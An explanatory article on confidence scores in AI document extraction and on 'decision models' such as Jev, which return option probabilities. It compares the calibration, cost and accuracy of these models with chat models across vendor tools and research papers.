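Gemini's 60% score on familiar documents looks poor partly because values had to match the answer key exactly, except for capitalization and spacing. On the shareholder notices, keeping only values with confidence scores above 0.90 raised accuracy only from 77% to 81.9%. A company that took the threshold literally would expect at most 10% of those values to be wrong, but 18.1% were.

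Location confidence also got worse on new documents, but about 120 labeled fields from the new type restored much of its performance, raising its AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. The small model's internal activity still contained the necessary information, but in a different pattern. A simple classifier fitted to the new documents reached 0.911, whereas one fitted to the familiar documents scored 0.493, no better than chance.

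Harikrishnan and colleagues also show that a useless system can get excellent scores on confidence metrics. Before training, the small model found only 1.9% of the locations in the shareholder notices, but its location confidence had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006 because a low probability was correct for nearly every field. Even at a threshold of 0.50, the system accepted only 1% of the locations.

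A plain text search can be a good substitute for the small trained model on some forms. Searching the OCR output for each value found 69% of the locations in the shareholder notices, compared with 59% for the trained model, because the values appear there exactly as printed. On familiar documents, the search found 57%, compared with 85% for the trained model. The search fails when the extractor has changed a value's format, for example by rewriting a date.

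### What deployed products do

Box, which stores and manages companies' files, sends the same request to a Gemini model several times and varies the replies, for example by rewording the prompt or changing the order of the fields. It keeps the most frequent value for each field and estimates the confidence from how often that value appears. In its developer guide, Box suggests accepting scores of at least 0.90, verifying those from 0.70 to 0.89 and reviewing anything lower. It warns that a score of 0.70 might be enough for tagging documents in a library but not for financial data from an invoice.

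The guide's sample reply has one field at 0.875 and another at 0.5. Both are multiples of one eighth, which would fit eight responses, although Box does not give the number. If the score is the share of eight responses that agree, one differing response would put a field below 0.90. Box describes the scores as calibrated but gives no test results in the guide, and it tells customers to track how often high-confidence values are right. A Box blog post describes an assessment that also uses document quality and the past accuracy of similar extractions.

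Extend, a document-processing company, is withdrawing its token-probability score and, in *Confidence Scores*, tells customers to use OCR confidence and a separate Review Agent instead. From version 4.6.0 of the main extraction software, the old score is empty. If an existing customer has a rule that sends a field to a clerk when the old score is below 0.9, the rule will never trigger, and Extend's software will report no error. OCR confidence is narrower than the old score because it measures only how reliably the software recognized the text. A due date copied from the wrong line can still score 0.99 if it is legible.

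Microsoft's Azure Content Understanding returns a confidence score and a source location for each field. *Azure Content Understanding* (Baeke, 2026) shows a reply in which an invoice number has a confidence of 0.989, a page number and the corners of a box around the value. Baeke advises against relying on the score alone. The score comes from a separately trained model because, according to *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026), language models tend to be overconfident when they report their own confidence. The article also describes a large insurer that calibrated the scores on its own documents, then used them with the source locations to choose what to check, cutting human review by nearly half.

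Changing the extraction model can make an existing confidence threshold unsafe. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) reports that a new scoring method improved AUROC by about 9% with GPT-4.1 and 14% with GPT-5.2, but that scores were significantly worse with GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. The guide recommends setting a separate threshold for each field and recalibrating after every model change, so a company that extracts 20 fields would need to check enough examples of all 20 each time.

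## Jev: a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text

Confidence scores for document fields take extra work because the underlying model only writes text. The startup TypeSafe AI opened Jev to early users on September 15, 2026. A developer sends Jev data and a list of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer instead of text. TypeSafe calls Jev a System One model, after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the name "decision model".

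### One support ticket

A request to Jev contains a state and one or more questions. The state is the text or JSON that the questions are about. TypeSafe's *Introduction* describes three types of question:

- Choice picks one option from a list of up to 255 and returns a probability for each.
- Score places the state on a scale of 2 to 10 ordered levels and returns a probability for each level, along with their average.
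- Noul, short for Bernoulli, returns the probability that a statement is true.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a site that compares Jev with chat models, includes a request recorded on September 21. A customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced, that two contractors need their money by Friday, and that the company's status page shows no problem. The software submits four questions about this ticket.

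| Question | Type | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle it: billing, technical, account or sales? | Choice | billing, 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer: calm (0), mildly annoyed (1), frustrated (2) or angry (3)? | Score | 2.34 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | 0.07 |

The 2.34 is the average level, weighted by probability. Jev gave "frustrated" a probability of 0.66, so the remaining 0.34 must have gone to "angry":

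$$0.66 \times 2 + 0.34 \times 3 = 2.34.$$

The company's own code acts on these numbers. In the sample code from Jevals, a ticket gets a priority reply if the second answer is above 0.9, so this ticket narrowly misses the cutoff. Jev's answers vary slightly between runs, so another run might give a different result. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers on Jev and similar models, cites a test in which up to 1.33% of decisions changed when researchers repeated the same 300 questions.

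Jev answers all the questions in parallel, and no answer can influence another. TypeSafe advises developers to ask narrow questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, then combine the answers in code. For example, a developer would ask separately about a startup's market size, technical feasibility and differentiation instead of asking Jev to rate its pitch. Extra questions add little delay. In one study that Tang and Zheng cite, asking for 17 labels on a contract instead of one raised the median response time from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds.

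TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and reports a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds. A request can contain about 32,000 tokens. Choice and Score also return a separate confidence value, which summarizes how concentrated the probabilities are, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. A later version, Jev 1.14, added a fourth question type, Box, which returns the coordinates of a rectangle around something in an image.

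### TypeSafe's case against chat models

Models have been excellent at chat for years but have automated little. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) argues that this is because developers trained them for a different job. Chat models learn to write replies that people like or answers that a program can verify, and neither kind of training rewards calibrated probabilities. Almeida founded TypeSafe after working at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT.

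Text also gives a model more freedom than software needs. A reply can contain the right value, a refusal or a made-up value, so developers have to parse and check it. TypeSafe calls this a mismatch, in which developers coerce a text generator into making decisions and then turn its text back into data. Generating text one token at a time is also slow and expensive.

Almeida's last argument is about confidence, which chat models tend to overstate and to report with inconsistent figures. Almeida argues that a company can't automate a task if the model does it correctly 95% of the time but doesn't indicate which 5% of cases it gets wrong.

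The argument about format has weakened because chat-model services now enforce schemas, with few exceptions. The argument about confidence is stronger, since stated confidence is often too high even in recent models. But companies may not need a new kind of model, because chat models already compute token probabilities, and the open alternatives to Jev use them.

### Reading probabilities off a fixed list of options

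TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, so nobody outside the company can say how it works, but open models with the same interface show how such a model can work. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) describes turning ordinary chat models into decision models without any training. The prompt contains the state, the question and the options, labeled A, B, C and so on, with an instruction to answer with one letter. The software runs the prompt through the model once and reads the score of each letter as a possible next token, without having the model write a letter.

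If $z_k$ is the score of option $k$ and there are $K$ options, a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \cdots + e^{z_K}}.$$

Suppose the scores for the support ticket are 5 for billing, 1.5 for technical, 0 for account and -1 for sales. The probabilities are then 0.962, 0.029, 0.006 and 0.002. The sum used to normalize the scores includes only the letters offered as choices, so this is the same rescaling that constrained decoding performs, applied to a one-token answer.

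Rescaling discards the probability of all other tokens, which in this case was almost zero. Gemma 4 31B, the largest model that Geuter and colleagues tested, gave 99.99% of its probability to the available letters. All the options may still be unsuitable, as with the invoice that fitted neither "approved" nor "rejected", so Jevals advises developers to include an "other" option.

The raw probabilities are often too extreme. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by the same number, $T$, before applying the softmax. With $T = 2$, the probability of billing falls from 0.96 to 0.77, and the order of the teams stays the same. Geuter and colleagues fitted $T$ on questions with known answers and got 6.0 for Gemma's choice questions and 7.2 for its yes/no questions, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme.

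With that correction, Gemma scored 79.6 and Jev scored 80.1 on the team's 2,352-question test, whose score combines accuracy and calibration. Fine-tuning Gemma on 261,561 example decisions, without reinforcement learning, raised its score to 89.0, but the team also used this test to choose some training settings. On seven public datasets, Gemma's average accuracy was 88.4% before fine-tuning and 88.2% after, compared with 88.0% for Jev. Jev led the fine-tuned model by 3.3 percentage points on six tests that depend more on general knowledge. An ordinary open model can therefore roughly match Jev at judging the text it is given, though Jev may have more general knowledge.

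The software that runs the fine-tuned models changes any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. It may do this because the public leaderboard JevBench treats some mid-range answers as abstentions. This is a serious drawback for a company, because a ticket at 0.5, the clearest candidate for human review, would look the same as one at 0.75.

### Changes for a single pass

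*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of decision models from the company Fastino Labs. The main version adapts the open model Qwen3.8-27B and uses 255 option codes instead of letters. For the support ticket, it would keep only the scores of four codes and apply the softmax to them.

In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, because later ones don't exist yet while the model is writing. GLiDE is a decision model that generates no text, so the whole request is available from the start. In 16 of its 64 layers, tokens can therefore also draw on later ones, which lets the model process the ticket in light of the question and options that follow.

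The team also trained GLiDE to reproduce the results of reasoning without doing the reasoning. A teacher model answered each training question both directly and after writing out its reasoning. If the direct answer had a confidence of at least 0.8, GLiDE learned to match it. Otherwise GLiDE learned to match the average of the two sets of probabilities.

In October 2026 GLiDE ranked first among 225 models on the Hugging Face Decision Index, which uses hidden test questions. It scored 71.5 with an expected calibration error of 2.0%, while Jev 1.14 scored 60.2 with an error of 8.0%. GLiDE answered 81.5% of all questions correctly. On the 56% of questions where its confidence was above 0.9, it answered 97.4% correctly. By mid-November, another index, from Artificial Analysis, listed decision models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all scored slightly to moderately below Jev.

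GLiDE keeps questions separate by processing each one as its own sequence, so it processes the ticket again for each question. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that processes the ticket once. It arranges the request as a tree, with the state at the root, the questions below it and the options below each question. Each part can draw only on itself and the parts above it, so the refund answer cannot depend on whether the software also asked about frustration. Options occupy equivalent positions, so their order has no effect. TypeSafe also promises separate answers but has not explained how Jev produces them.

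### Reasoning only when unsure

A single pass leaves no room for intermediate steps, so decision models have the same weakness as a schema with only an answer field. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with models that can reason before answering. The AutoThink version first answers in one pass and returns that answer if the most probable option has a probability of at least 0.9. Otherwise, it writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, computes the probabilities again, and returns a weighted average of the two sets, with a weight of 0.75 on the second and 0.25 on the first.

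In one example, a policy sends data-export requests under a legal hold to a person, but exempts exports of fewer than 100 records. Another rule approves small exports from people who have made fewer than two in the past month. The request is for eight records, is under a legal hold, and is the requester's first that month. The model missed the exemption when it answered in one pass, but found it after 159 tokens of reasoning.

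| | Escalate | Approve (correct) | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0.567 | 0.408 | 0.026 |
| After reasoning | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.001 |
| Final answer | 0.145 | 0.848 | 0.007 |

The team's test of such policies and calculations has 7,800 questions. The largest model answered 39% of them directly, with 96% accuracy. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the rest from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94.

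The averaging makes some correct answers look doubtful. An option that starts at 0.408 can't finish above $0.25 \times 0.408 + 0.75 = 0.852$, even if the model gives it a probability of 1 after reasoning. Any option that starts below 0.6 can't reach 0.9. A company with a threshold of 0.9 would send the export request to a person even though the model had resolved it.

### Training for calibrated probabilities

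To train a model for calibration, developers need a measure of error that is lowest when the stated probability is honest. Squared error has this property. Suppose that, among many similar tickets, billing is the right team with frequency $q$, and the model gives billing a probability of $p$. Let $Y$ be 1 when billing is right and 0 when it is wrong. The expected squared error is

$$E[(p - Y)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

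The model can't affect the last term, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a stated probability of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1. Using the ordinary distance between $p$ and $Y$ instead would teach the model to report certainty, because the expected distance is 0.42 for a stated probability of 0.7 but only 0.30 for 1.

The Brier score uses squared error, and the logarithmic score used in most language-model training also rewards honest probabilities. For their reasoning stage, Zhuang and colleagues use a variant that puts extra weight on errors at high probabilities, where companies tend to set thresholds, but the best probability to report is still $q$.

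These methods need the right answer to every training question, and a company's records may not contain it. If the billing team returns a ticket, the records show that billing was the wrong choice but not which team was right. Reinforcement learning can use such records because it needs only a reward for the option chosen. TypeSafe calls its method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD) but has not published the reward it uses.

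Antunes and colleagues analyze a reward from an open reimplementation. The model picks option $a$ with its own probability $p_a$, and the reward is

$$r_a = c_a - p_a,$$

where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then adjusts the model in the direction $r_a \nabla \log p_a$, called the policy gradient. A positive reward makes option $a$ more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The program treats $r_a$ as a constant, even though it contains $p_a$. Because the model picks option $a$ with probability $p_a$, that option's share of the average adjustment is $p_a$ times $r_a \nabla \log p_a$. The product $p_a \nabla \log p_a$ is simply $\nabla p_a$, so the share equals

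$$r_a \nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2} \nabla (c_a - p_a)^2.$$

Summed over all the options, this is half the adjustment that reduces squared error fastest, so the reward pushes the model in the same direction as training directly on squared error.

Suppose there are only two teams, billing is right 70% of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Choosing billing earns an average reward of $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, and choosing the other team earns $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. The adjustments lower the probability of billing until both averages reach zero, at 0.7. If the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the averages would be 0.7 and 0.3 whatever probabilities the model gave them, so the probability of billing would rise toward 1. *SanSi* (2026), which describes another decision model, explains the subtraction as a penalty for confidence, because a wrong answer loses more when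 the model gave it a higher probability.

Treating the reward as a constant is essential here. A program that simply maximized the average reward would settle on 0.6 for billing, because lowering the model's probabilities could also raise the reward. But treating the reward as a constant can fail with other rewards. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) shows that it drops part of the gradient when the reward is the Brier score of the chosen option's probability. With two options, that score is the same whichever option the model picks, so the average adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing.

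Researchers used a related reward in reasoning models before Jev. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence figure. The reward combines correctness with a Brier-based term, and its expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. When confidence is stated accurately, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, so the model can't gain by choosing a poor answer and reporting low confidence.

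It is unclear how much reinforcement learning adds when the right answers are known. Antunes and colleagues instead train directly on scoring rules, which aims for the same result without the noise of random picks. *SanSi* compared the two approaches in three pairs of training runs. Both were about 72% accurate, but reinforcement learning had a slightly lower ECE in each pair, averaging 0.076 compared with 0.093. Geuter and colleagues surpassed Jev on their own test without any reinforcement learning.

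None of these methods guarantees calibration on a company's own data. The derivation gives the best probability for the training examples, but the model may not learn it, and the label "billing" may be correct less often for new tickets than for the training examples. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a similar training stage for audio and notes that calibration "remains an empirical property".

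Calibration can also fail because of how software uses the answers. Zhuang and colleagues used one of their models to judge whether other models' responses were correct. When it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the response was correct 92% of the time. But when software picked the highest-scoring of 32 responses, the picked responses with scores in that range were correct only 78% of the time. Picking the highest score favors responses that the model happens to overrate.

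### Testing the launch claims

Almeida writes that Jev never makes type errors and that a single counterexample would disprove this. The claim is sound for any model that works like the open ones, because the output is a list of probabilities for options the developer supplied, so it can't break off halfway or be a refusal. Valid answers can still be wrong. In a 1,000-case test in *Decision Models* (2026), the single-pass StartLux model returned a valid answer every time, but the answer was wrong in 4.7% of cases.

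The claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate is true only in the sense that it can't invent text, such as the name of a fifth team or a refund policy. It can still answer that a customer wants a refund when the ticket never mentions one, and a program that acts on that answer would issue the refund just as it would after an invented sentence.

According to Almeida, Jev is 40 to 200 times faster than chat models of similar intelligence on suitable tasks. The figures come from TypeSafe's own workflows, which the company generally runs from laptops on the West Coast, where its service is based. Jevals found a much smaller difference of at most five times, with median response times of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six chat models. On the support ticket, Jev took 0.45 seconds and Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38.

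Jev's costs also overlapped with those of the chat models. A thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the chat models. Almeida acknowledges that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidized.

The ratios are much larger in some kinds of work. Tang and Zheng cite a study of grading against written criteria in which Jev was 30 to 220 times faster and 29 to 325 times cheaper than small, fast chat models. In another study, storing the answers to repeated requests cut the typical time difference to less than a millisecond. The advantage therefore depends on how much text the chat model would write and how often requests repeat.

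TypeSafe's evidence for Jev's intelligence is the weakest part of the launch. Tang and Zheng report that the company published no results on public benchmarks and instead compared Jev's answers on its own workflows with the average answer of two leading chat models. This test measures agreement with those models rather than accuracy. Jev would lose points for correctly sending the payout ticket to billing if both models chose the technical team, and a well-calibrated model would lose points for its lower probabilities if both were overconfident. The test also can't show that Jev is better than the models that supply the reference answers.

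The comparison also puts other chat models at a disadvantage, because TypeSafe's software asks them to state their probabilities instead of reading their token probabilities. Geuter and colleagues tested Jev and Gemma, without fine-tuning Gemma, on 348 of TypeSafe's public examples. Jev's top choice matched the most probable reference answer 87.0% of the time, and Gemma's matched it 87.5% of the time. Independent researchers have found Jev less accurate than the best chat models on tasks labeled by people.

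In the launch post, Almeida calls Jev calibrated because "higher confidence means higher accuracy". This describes ranking ability, which a badly overconfident model can also have. TypeSafe's stated training goal is calibration in the proper sense, but independent tests suggest that Jev's calibration varies by task.

### Classification under a new name

Software that assigns text to categories is much older than chat models, and some critics regard Jev as a return to it. Traditional classifiers need labeled examples for a fixed set of categories and must be retrained to add a new one. With Jev, a developer describes the options in words and can change them with every request. Witteveen (2026), in *Companies are paying LLMs to generate text for decisions*, notes that researchers had already built classifiers of this kind by 2019, but that they were unreliable on unfamiliar subjects.

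Witteveen attributes the revival to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. BERT, a standard classification model from 2018, was trained on about 3.3 billion words. Its successor ModernBERT, from 2024, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. An open project called SemIf shows that a decision model may need little beyond pretraining. It reads the option scores of a small Qwen model without further training. In one test, it answered 21 questions in about one second. The same model took more than five seconds to write the answers as JSON, and the two methods agreed on 18 of 21.

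Tang and Zheng similarly found no independent accuracy advantage in the early papers for a special decision interface over reading a language model's option probabilities. One team trained the same model both ways and got an average accuracy of 76.1% each time. However, only five of the 27 papers that evaluated a model clearly included such a comparison. The evidence supports the narrow conclusion that returning probabilities over fixed options does not by itself make a model more accurate, though Jev may be faster, cheaper or better trained than the alternatives.

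### A number without reasons

Willison objects that Jev gives no reasons. If it marks an email as spam, nobody can ask which part of the email led to that decision. He hopes no company uses it to rank job applicants, because the number could conceal all kinds of bias. As an experiment, he asked Jev "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cupertino, the wealthy home of Apple, came first, and East Palo Alto, a much poorer city, came last.

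Chat models can explain their answers, though Willison points out that the explanations may be neither accurate nor useful. An explanation can still reveal that the model misread the input, for example by mistaking a bounced payout for a refund request. Jev gives no explanation, so a developer has to find such errors by changing the input and seeing how the probability changes. Hundreds of these experiments cost only a few cents.

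Asking narrower questions can make it easier to see how part of a decision was made. Antunes and colleagues do this for a public legal office that must judge how urgent each court message is. Their model separately estimates what kind of action the court requires, whether it has issued an injunction and whether there is a penalty. Ordinary code then applies a written rule to these probabilities and the deadline. For example, an injunction makes a message at least level 3, and a deadline in hours makes it level 4. A lawyer who disagrees with the result can see whether the rule or one of the estimates caused it. But if the model wrongly detects an injunction, the lawyer still has to read the message to find out why.

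## Jev and nineteen chat models on the same labeling tasks

TypeSafe's model Jev returns choices and probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe evaluated it by measuring its agreement with two chat models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared Jev's answers with human labels in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They ran Jev and 19 chat models on the same 7,977 items. Jev was less accurate than the best chat model on nearly every task, but far cheaper. Its confidence was better calibrated than that of most chat models, though not that of the three best.

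### The tasks and the plan

The 18 tasks come from a collection that Ziems and colleagues published in 2024 to test whether language models can label text for social scientists. Each item is a text with a fixed list of options. One task is to decide whether a news headline is misinformation, and others involve labeling politeness, political leaning or features of Indian English. Software that routes support tickets makes the same kind of choice about different texts.

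The chat models received the original prompts plus one line asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. Jev received the same instructions and option descriptions, formatted as a Choice question. In a check on three tasks, the extra line changed the chat models' accuracy by a median of 0.2 percentage points. The OpenAI and Gemini models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might have done better with more reasoning.

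Ibrahim and Zaki registered their tasks, measures and predictions in advance. They used three tasks as a pilot and drew the main results from the other 15. The plan contained three predictions about Jev's confidence, and all three failed.

### Macro-F1

The main measure of accuracy is macro-F1, which gives every option equal weight, no matter how rare. In the empathy task, for example, a model judges whether a reply in a peer-support conversation explores the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. Each level has 166 items, and the table shows how Jev labeled them.

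| Correct label | Jev: strong | Jev: weak | Jev: none | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 26 | 136 | 0.046 |
| Weak | 5 | 28 | 133 | 0.240 |
| None | 0 | 13 | 153 | 0.520 |

Precision is the share of Jev's uses of a label that were right, and recall is the share of items with that label that Jev found. Jev chose "none" 422 times and was right 153 times, a precision of 0.363. It found 153 of the 166 items that belonged there, a recall of 0.922. F1 combines the two so that a low value of either one pulls the result down:

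$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.363 \times 0.922}{0.363 + 0.922} \approx 0.520.$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three values, which is 0.269, or 26.9 points. Jev's accuracy on the task was 37.1%, barely above the 33.3% it would get by choosing "none" every time.

Jev's lead can also be larger in accuracy than in macro-F1. On the Indian English task, Jev labeled 71.1% of the items correctly and the best chat model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled 46.2% correctly, but Jev led by only 4.2 points in macro-F1. One of the 23 labels appears to cover about 44% of the items, and macro-F1 gives that label no more weight than the others. A company whose tickets are mostly about billing might care more about accuracy, unless its rare tickets are more expensive.

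### Accuracy and cost

Jev trailed the best chat model on 14 of the 15 tasks, and the deficit was statistically significant on 12 of them. It led only on the Indian English task, by a margin within the range of chance. The median gap across all 15 tasks was 11.6 points.

That comparison puts Jev at a disadvantage because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best chat model separately for each task, using scores on the test items. A company would normally choose one model beforehand. In the paper's results, the median gap between Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model with the highest median score, was 8.2 points, and Jev scored lower on 13 tasks. Jev's median score of 58.1 was higher than those of five chat models, including both Llama 4 models and DeepSeek V3.2.

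Labeling all 7,977 items cost $0.21 with Jev and between $0.34 and $62.99 with the chat models. The best chat model for each task cost a median of 44 times as much as Jev. But Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B cost only about twice as much as Jev, and both had slightly higher median scores.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), a later comparison, found that whether Jev was cheaper than the newer GPT-6 Luna depended on which OpenAI prices applied. It repeated seven published political-science studies with Jev, Luna and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. At OpenAI's batch prices, for results within a day, Luna was cheaper than Jev on six of the seven main tasks and cost about the same on the other. At prices for immediate answers, Jev was cheaper on six. Jev's free output saves little when a chat model writes only about four tokens per answer, and Jev's input token count was 1.2 to 3.3 times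 Luna's for the same decision. Jev was several times faster, taking 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision compared with 0.75 to 1.04 for Luna.

A company with plenty of labeled records can also train a separate classifier for each task. Ziems and colleagues did this with RoBERTa-large, an older kind of classifier. On 9 of the 17 tasks with a published result, it still beat the best 2026 model that had not been trained for the task.

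### Invalid answers and an enforced schema

Jev returned no invalid answers. The chat models returned 9 to 392 each, or up to 4.9% of the items, because the main test did not enforce a schema. Most of Mistral Medium's 392 came from one pilot task on implicit hate speech. The reported accuracies count invalid answers as wrong, although a note in the paper's appendix describes those answers as excluded.

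To see whether this put the chat models at a disadvantage, Ibrahim and Zaki reran one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a schema that listed each task's options. Its median macro-F1 rose only from 66.9 to 67.6, and its invalid answers fell from 34 to 16. Some remained because the service occasionally fell back to unconstrained text even when asked to enforce the schema.

With enforcement, invalid answers on the hate-speech task fell from 24 to 1 and accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%. If the 23 repaired answers were about as accurate as the rest, they account for 2.7 points of the 3.2-point gain. Enforcement had a similar effect in the Structured Output Benchmark's audio test.

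Accuracy rose more than this on the task with the most options, which is to choose a film character's type from a list of 114. It went from 31.0% to 41.6%, about 12 more correct answers out of 113. Only seven more answers were valid, so listing the options may also have helped the model choose. One model and 113 items are a weak basis for a general rule. The control makes it unlikely that missing schemas explain Gemini's results on the other tasks. It is weaker evidence about Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave 93 invalid answers to the 114 film-character items.

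### Calibration without token probabilities

None of the 19 chat-model services returned usable token probabilities, even for open models such as Llama 4, whose probabilities are available to anyone who runs the model directly. A service that does return probabilities may leave some out. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns them for at most five candidate tokens at each step of GPT-6 Luna's answer, so some levels of a nine-level scale will have no probability. It returns none if the model reasons first.

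Ibrahim and Zaki had to compare the chat models' stated confidence with the confidence value that Jev returns alongside its probabilities. Jev's median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157 with that value and would have been 0.168 with the probability of its chosen option. The table shows Jev, six chat models and one small decision model. The third column shows the ECE after a correction, and the last two columns use the uncorrected confidence.

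| Model | Median ECE | ECE after correction | Correct at 0.9 or above | Coverage at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 86.2% | 25.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 95.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 94.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | 0.128 | 0.123 | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.121 | 81.5% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 0.083 | 79.7% | 74.2% |
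| Llama 4 Scout | 0.312 | 0.060 | 65.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.133 | 63.7% | 86.2% |

Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than every chat model. Jev beat 16 of the 19 but lost to the three Claude models at the top of the table. Early research had found that stated confidence was generally too high, and this was still true of most of these models.

The Claude models' lead depends partly on how ECE groups answers into bins. Chat models tend to give round numbers as their confidence, so their answers cluster in a few bins. With bins that each hold the same number of answers, Fable's ECE rises to 0.123 and Sonnet's to 0.156, while Jev's is 0.154. Only Opus 5 keeps a large lead, at 0.089.

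The comparison also doesn't show how Jev would perform against real token probabilities. Denney and DiGiuseppe tested this on eight labeling and comparison tasks, asking each question once. Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna on all eight and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on seven. When the task was to judge which of two political parties was further right, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's and 16% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Jev had no consistent advantage over Qwen. Luna did better than Jev on a task where Luna wrote its probabilities in the reply, so a model's stated confidence can be more accurate than its token probabilities.

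### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Much of Jev's advantage over the other chat models disappears after recalibration. Ibrahim and Zaki used the 1,430 items of the pilot tasks to fit one temperature $T$ for each model. The correction turns a confidence $p$ into

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}},$$

which pulls confidence toward 0.5 when $T$ is above 1. On the 15 evaluation tasks, 15 of the 19 chat models then had a lower ECE than Jev, up from three.

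A company still could not automate much with some of these corrected figures. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest ECE of all after correction, but its temperature was 8.4, which turns a stated confidence of 0.95 into 0.59 and 0.99 into 0.63. These figures are closer to how often the model is right, but almost no answers would pass a threshold of 0.90, and their ranking is no better than before.

### A small model with a low ECE

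Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD is an open decision model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained with the reward that subtracts the model's own probability from the outcome. It had a lower ECE than Jev, but its confidence scores would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Its median macro-F1 was only 36.1, and most of the scores were near 0.5. The ECE was low because the model was often wrong and its confidence was modest enough to match. Almost no answers reached 0.9, so a company with that threshold would automate almost nothing, and a much lower threshold would let through many errors.

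Ibrahim and Zaki also measured how accuracy changes as coverage grows from the most confident answers to all of them. The area under that curve was 0.505 for the small model and 0.775 for Jev. If confidence carried no information, the area would equal the model's overall accuracy, so frequent errors also lower it. The small model's low area alone therefore can't establish their conclusion that its confidence has almost no ranking value. Fourteen chat models had a higher median macro-F1 than Jev, but only four had a larger area, which suggests that Jev's confidence orders its answers well.

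The paper's Brier scores for Jev and the chat models are on different scales, so Jev's higher median (0.539, compared with 0.201 for Opus 5) doesn't show that it did worse. The paper gives no formula, but Jev scored 1.160 on the empathy task, and the squared error of a single confidence figure can't exceed 1. The decision models' scores must therefore add up the squared errors for all the options, with a maximum of 2, while the chat models' scores use only their stated confidence.

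On questions with two options, the sum is twice the single error, so halving Jev's score makes it comparable to the chat models' scores. On the misinformation task, this gives Jev 0.149, close to GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.143 and somewhat worse than Fable's 0.122. On predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic, Jev gets 0.36 and Fable 0.241. Jev did worse there than a constant confidence of 0.5, which would score 0.25.

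Comparisons among the decision models are sound because all their scores use the full set of options. On the 14 tasks that both Jev and the small model could do, Jev's median score was 0.534 and the small model's was 0.662.

Decision models define "confidence" differently. Von, an open model, reports the gap between its two highest probabilities as its confidence. Its median ECE was 0.301 when computed from that gap but 0.081 when computed from the probability of its chosen option. A company that replaces one decision model with another therefore has to check what the confidence field contains before it keeps its old threshold.

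### When high confidence was wrong

On the median task, 81.5% of the answers Jev gave with a confidence of 0.9 or above were right, whereas a company relying on those scores would expect at least 90%. Ibrahim and Zaki had set a target of 85%, which Jev reached on six of the 14 tasks where it gave any answers with that much confidence. Of these answers, 97.5% were right on figurative language but only 61.1% on the toxicity task, which asks for a forecast from the start of a conversation. Jev gave 64% of the toxicity items a confidence of at least 0.9, even though nobody can be very sure of such a forecast.

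Empathy was the worst case. Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of 0.9 or above, but only 38% of those answers were right. That is about 240 confident errors in 498 items, and a clerk who checked only the low-confidence answers would see none of them.

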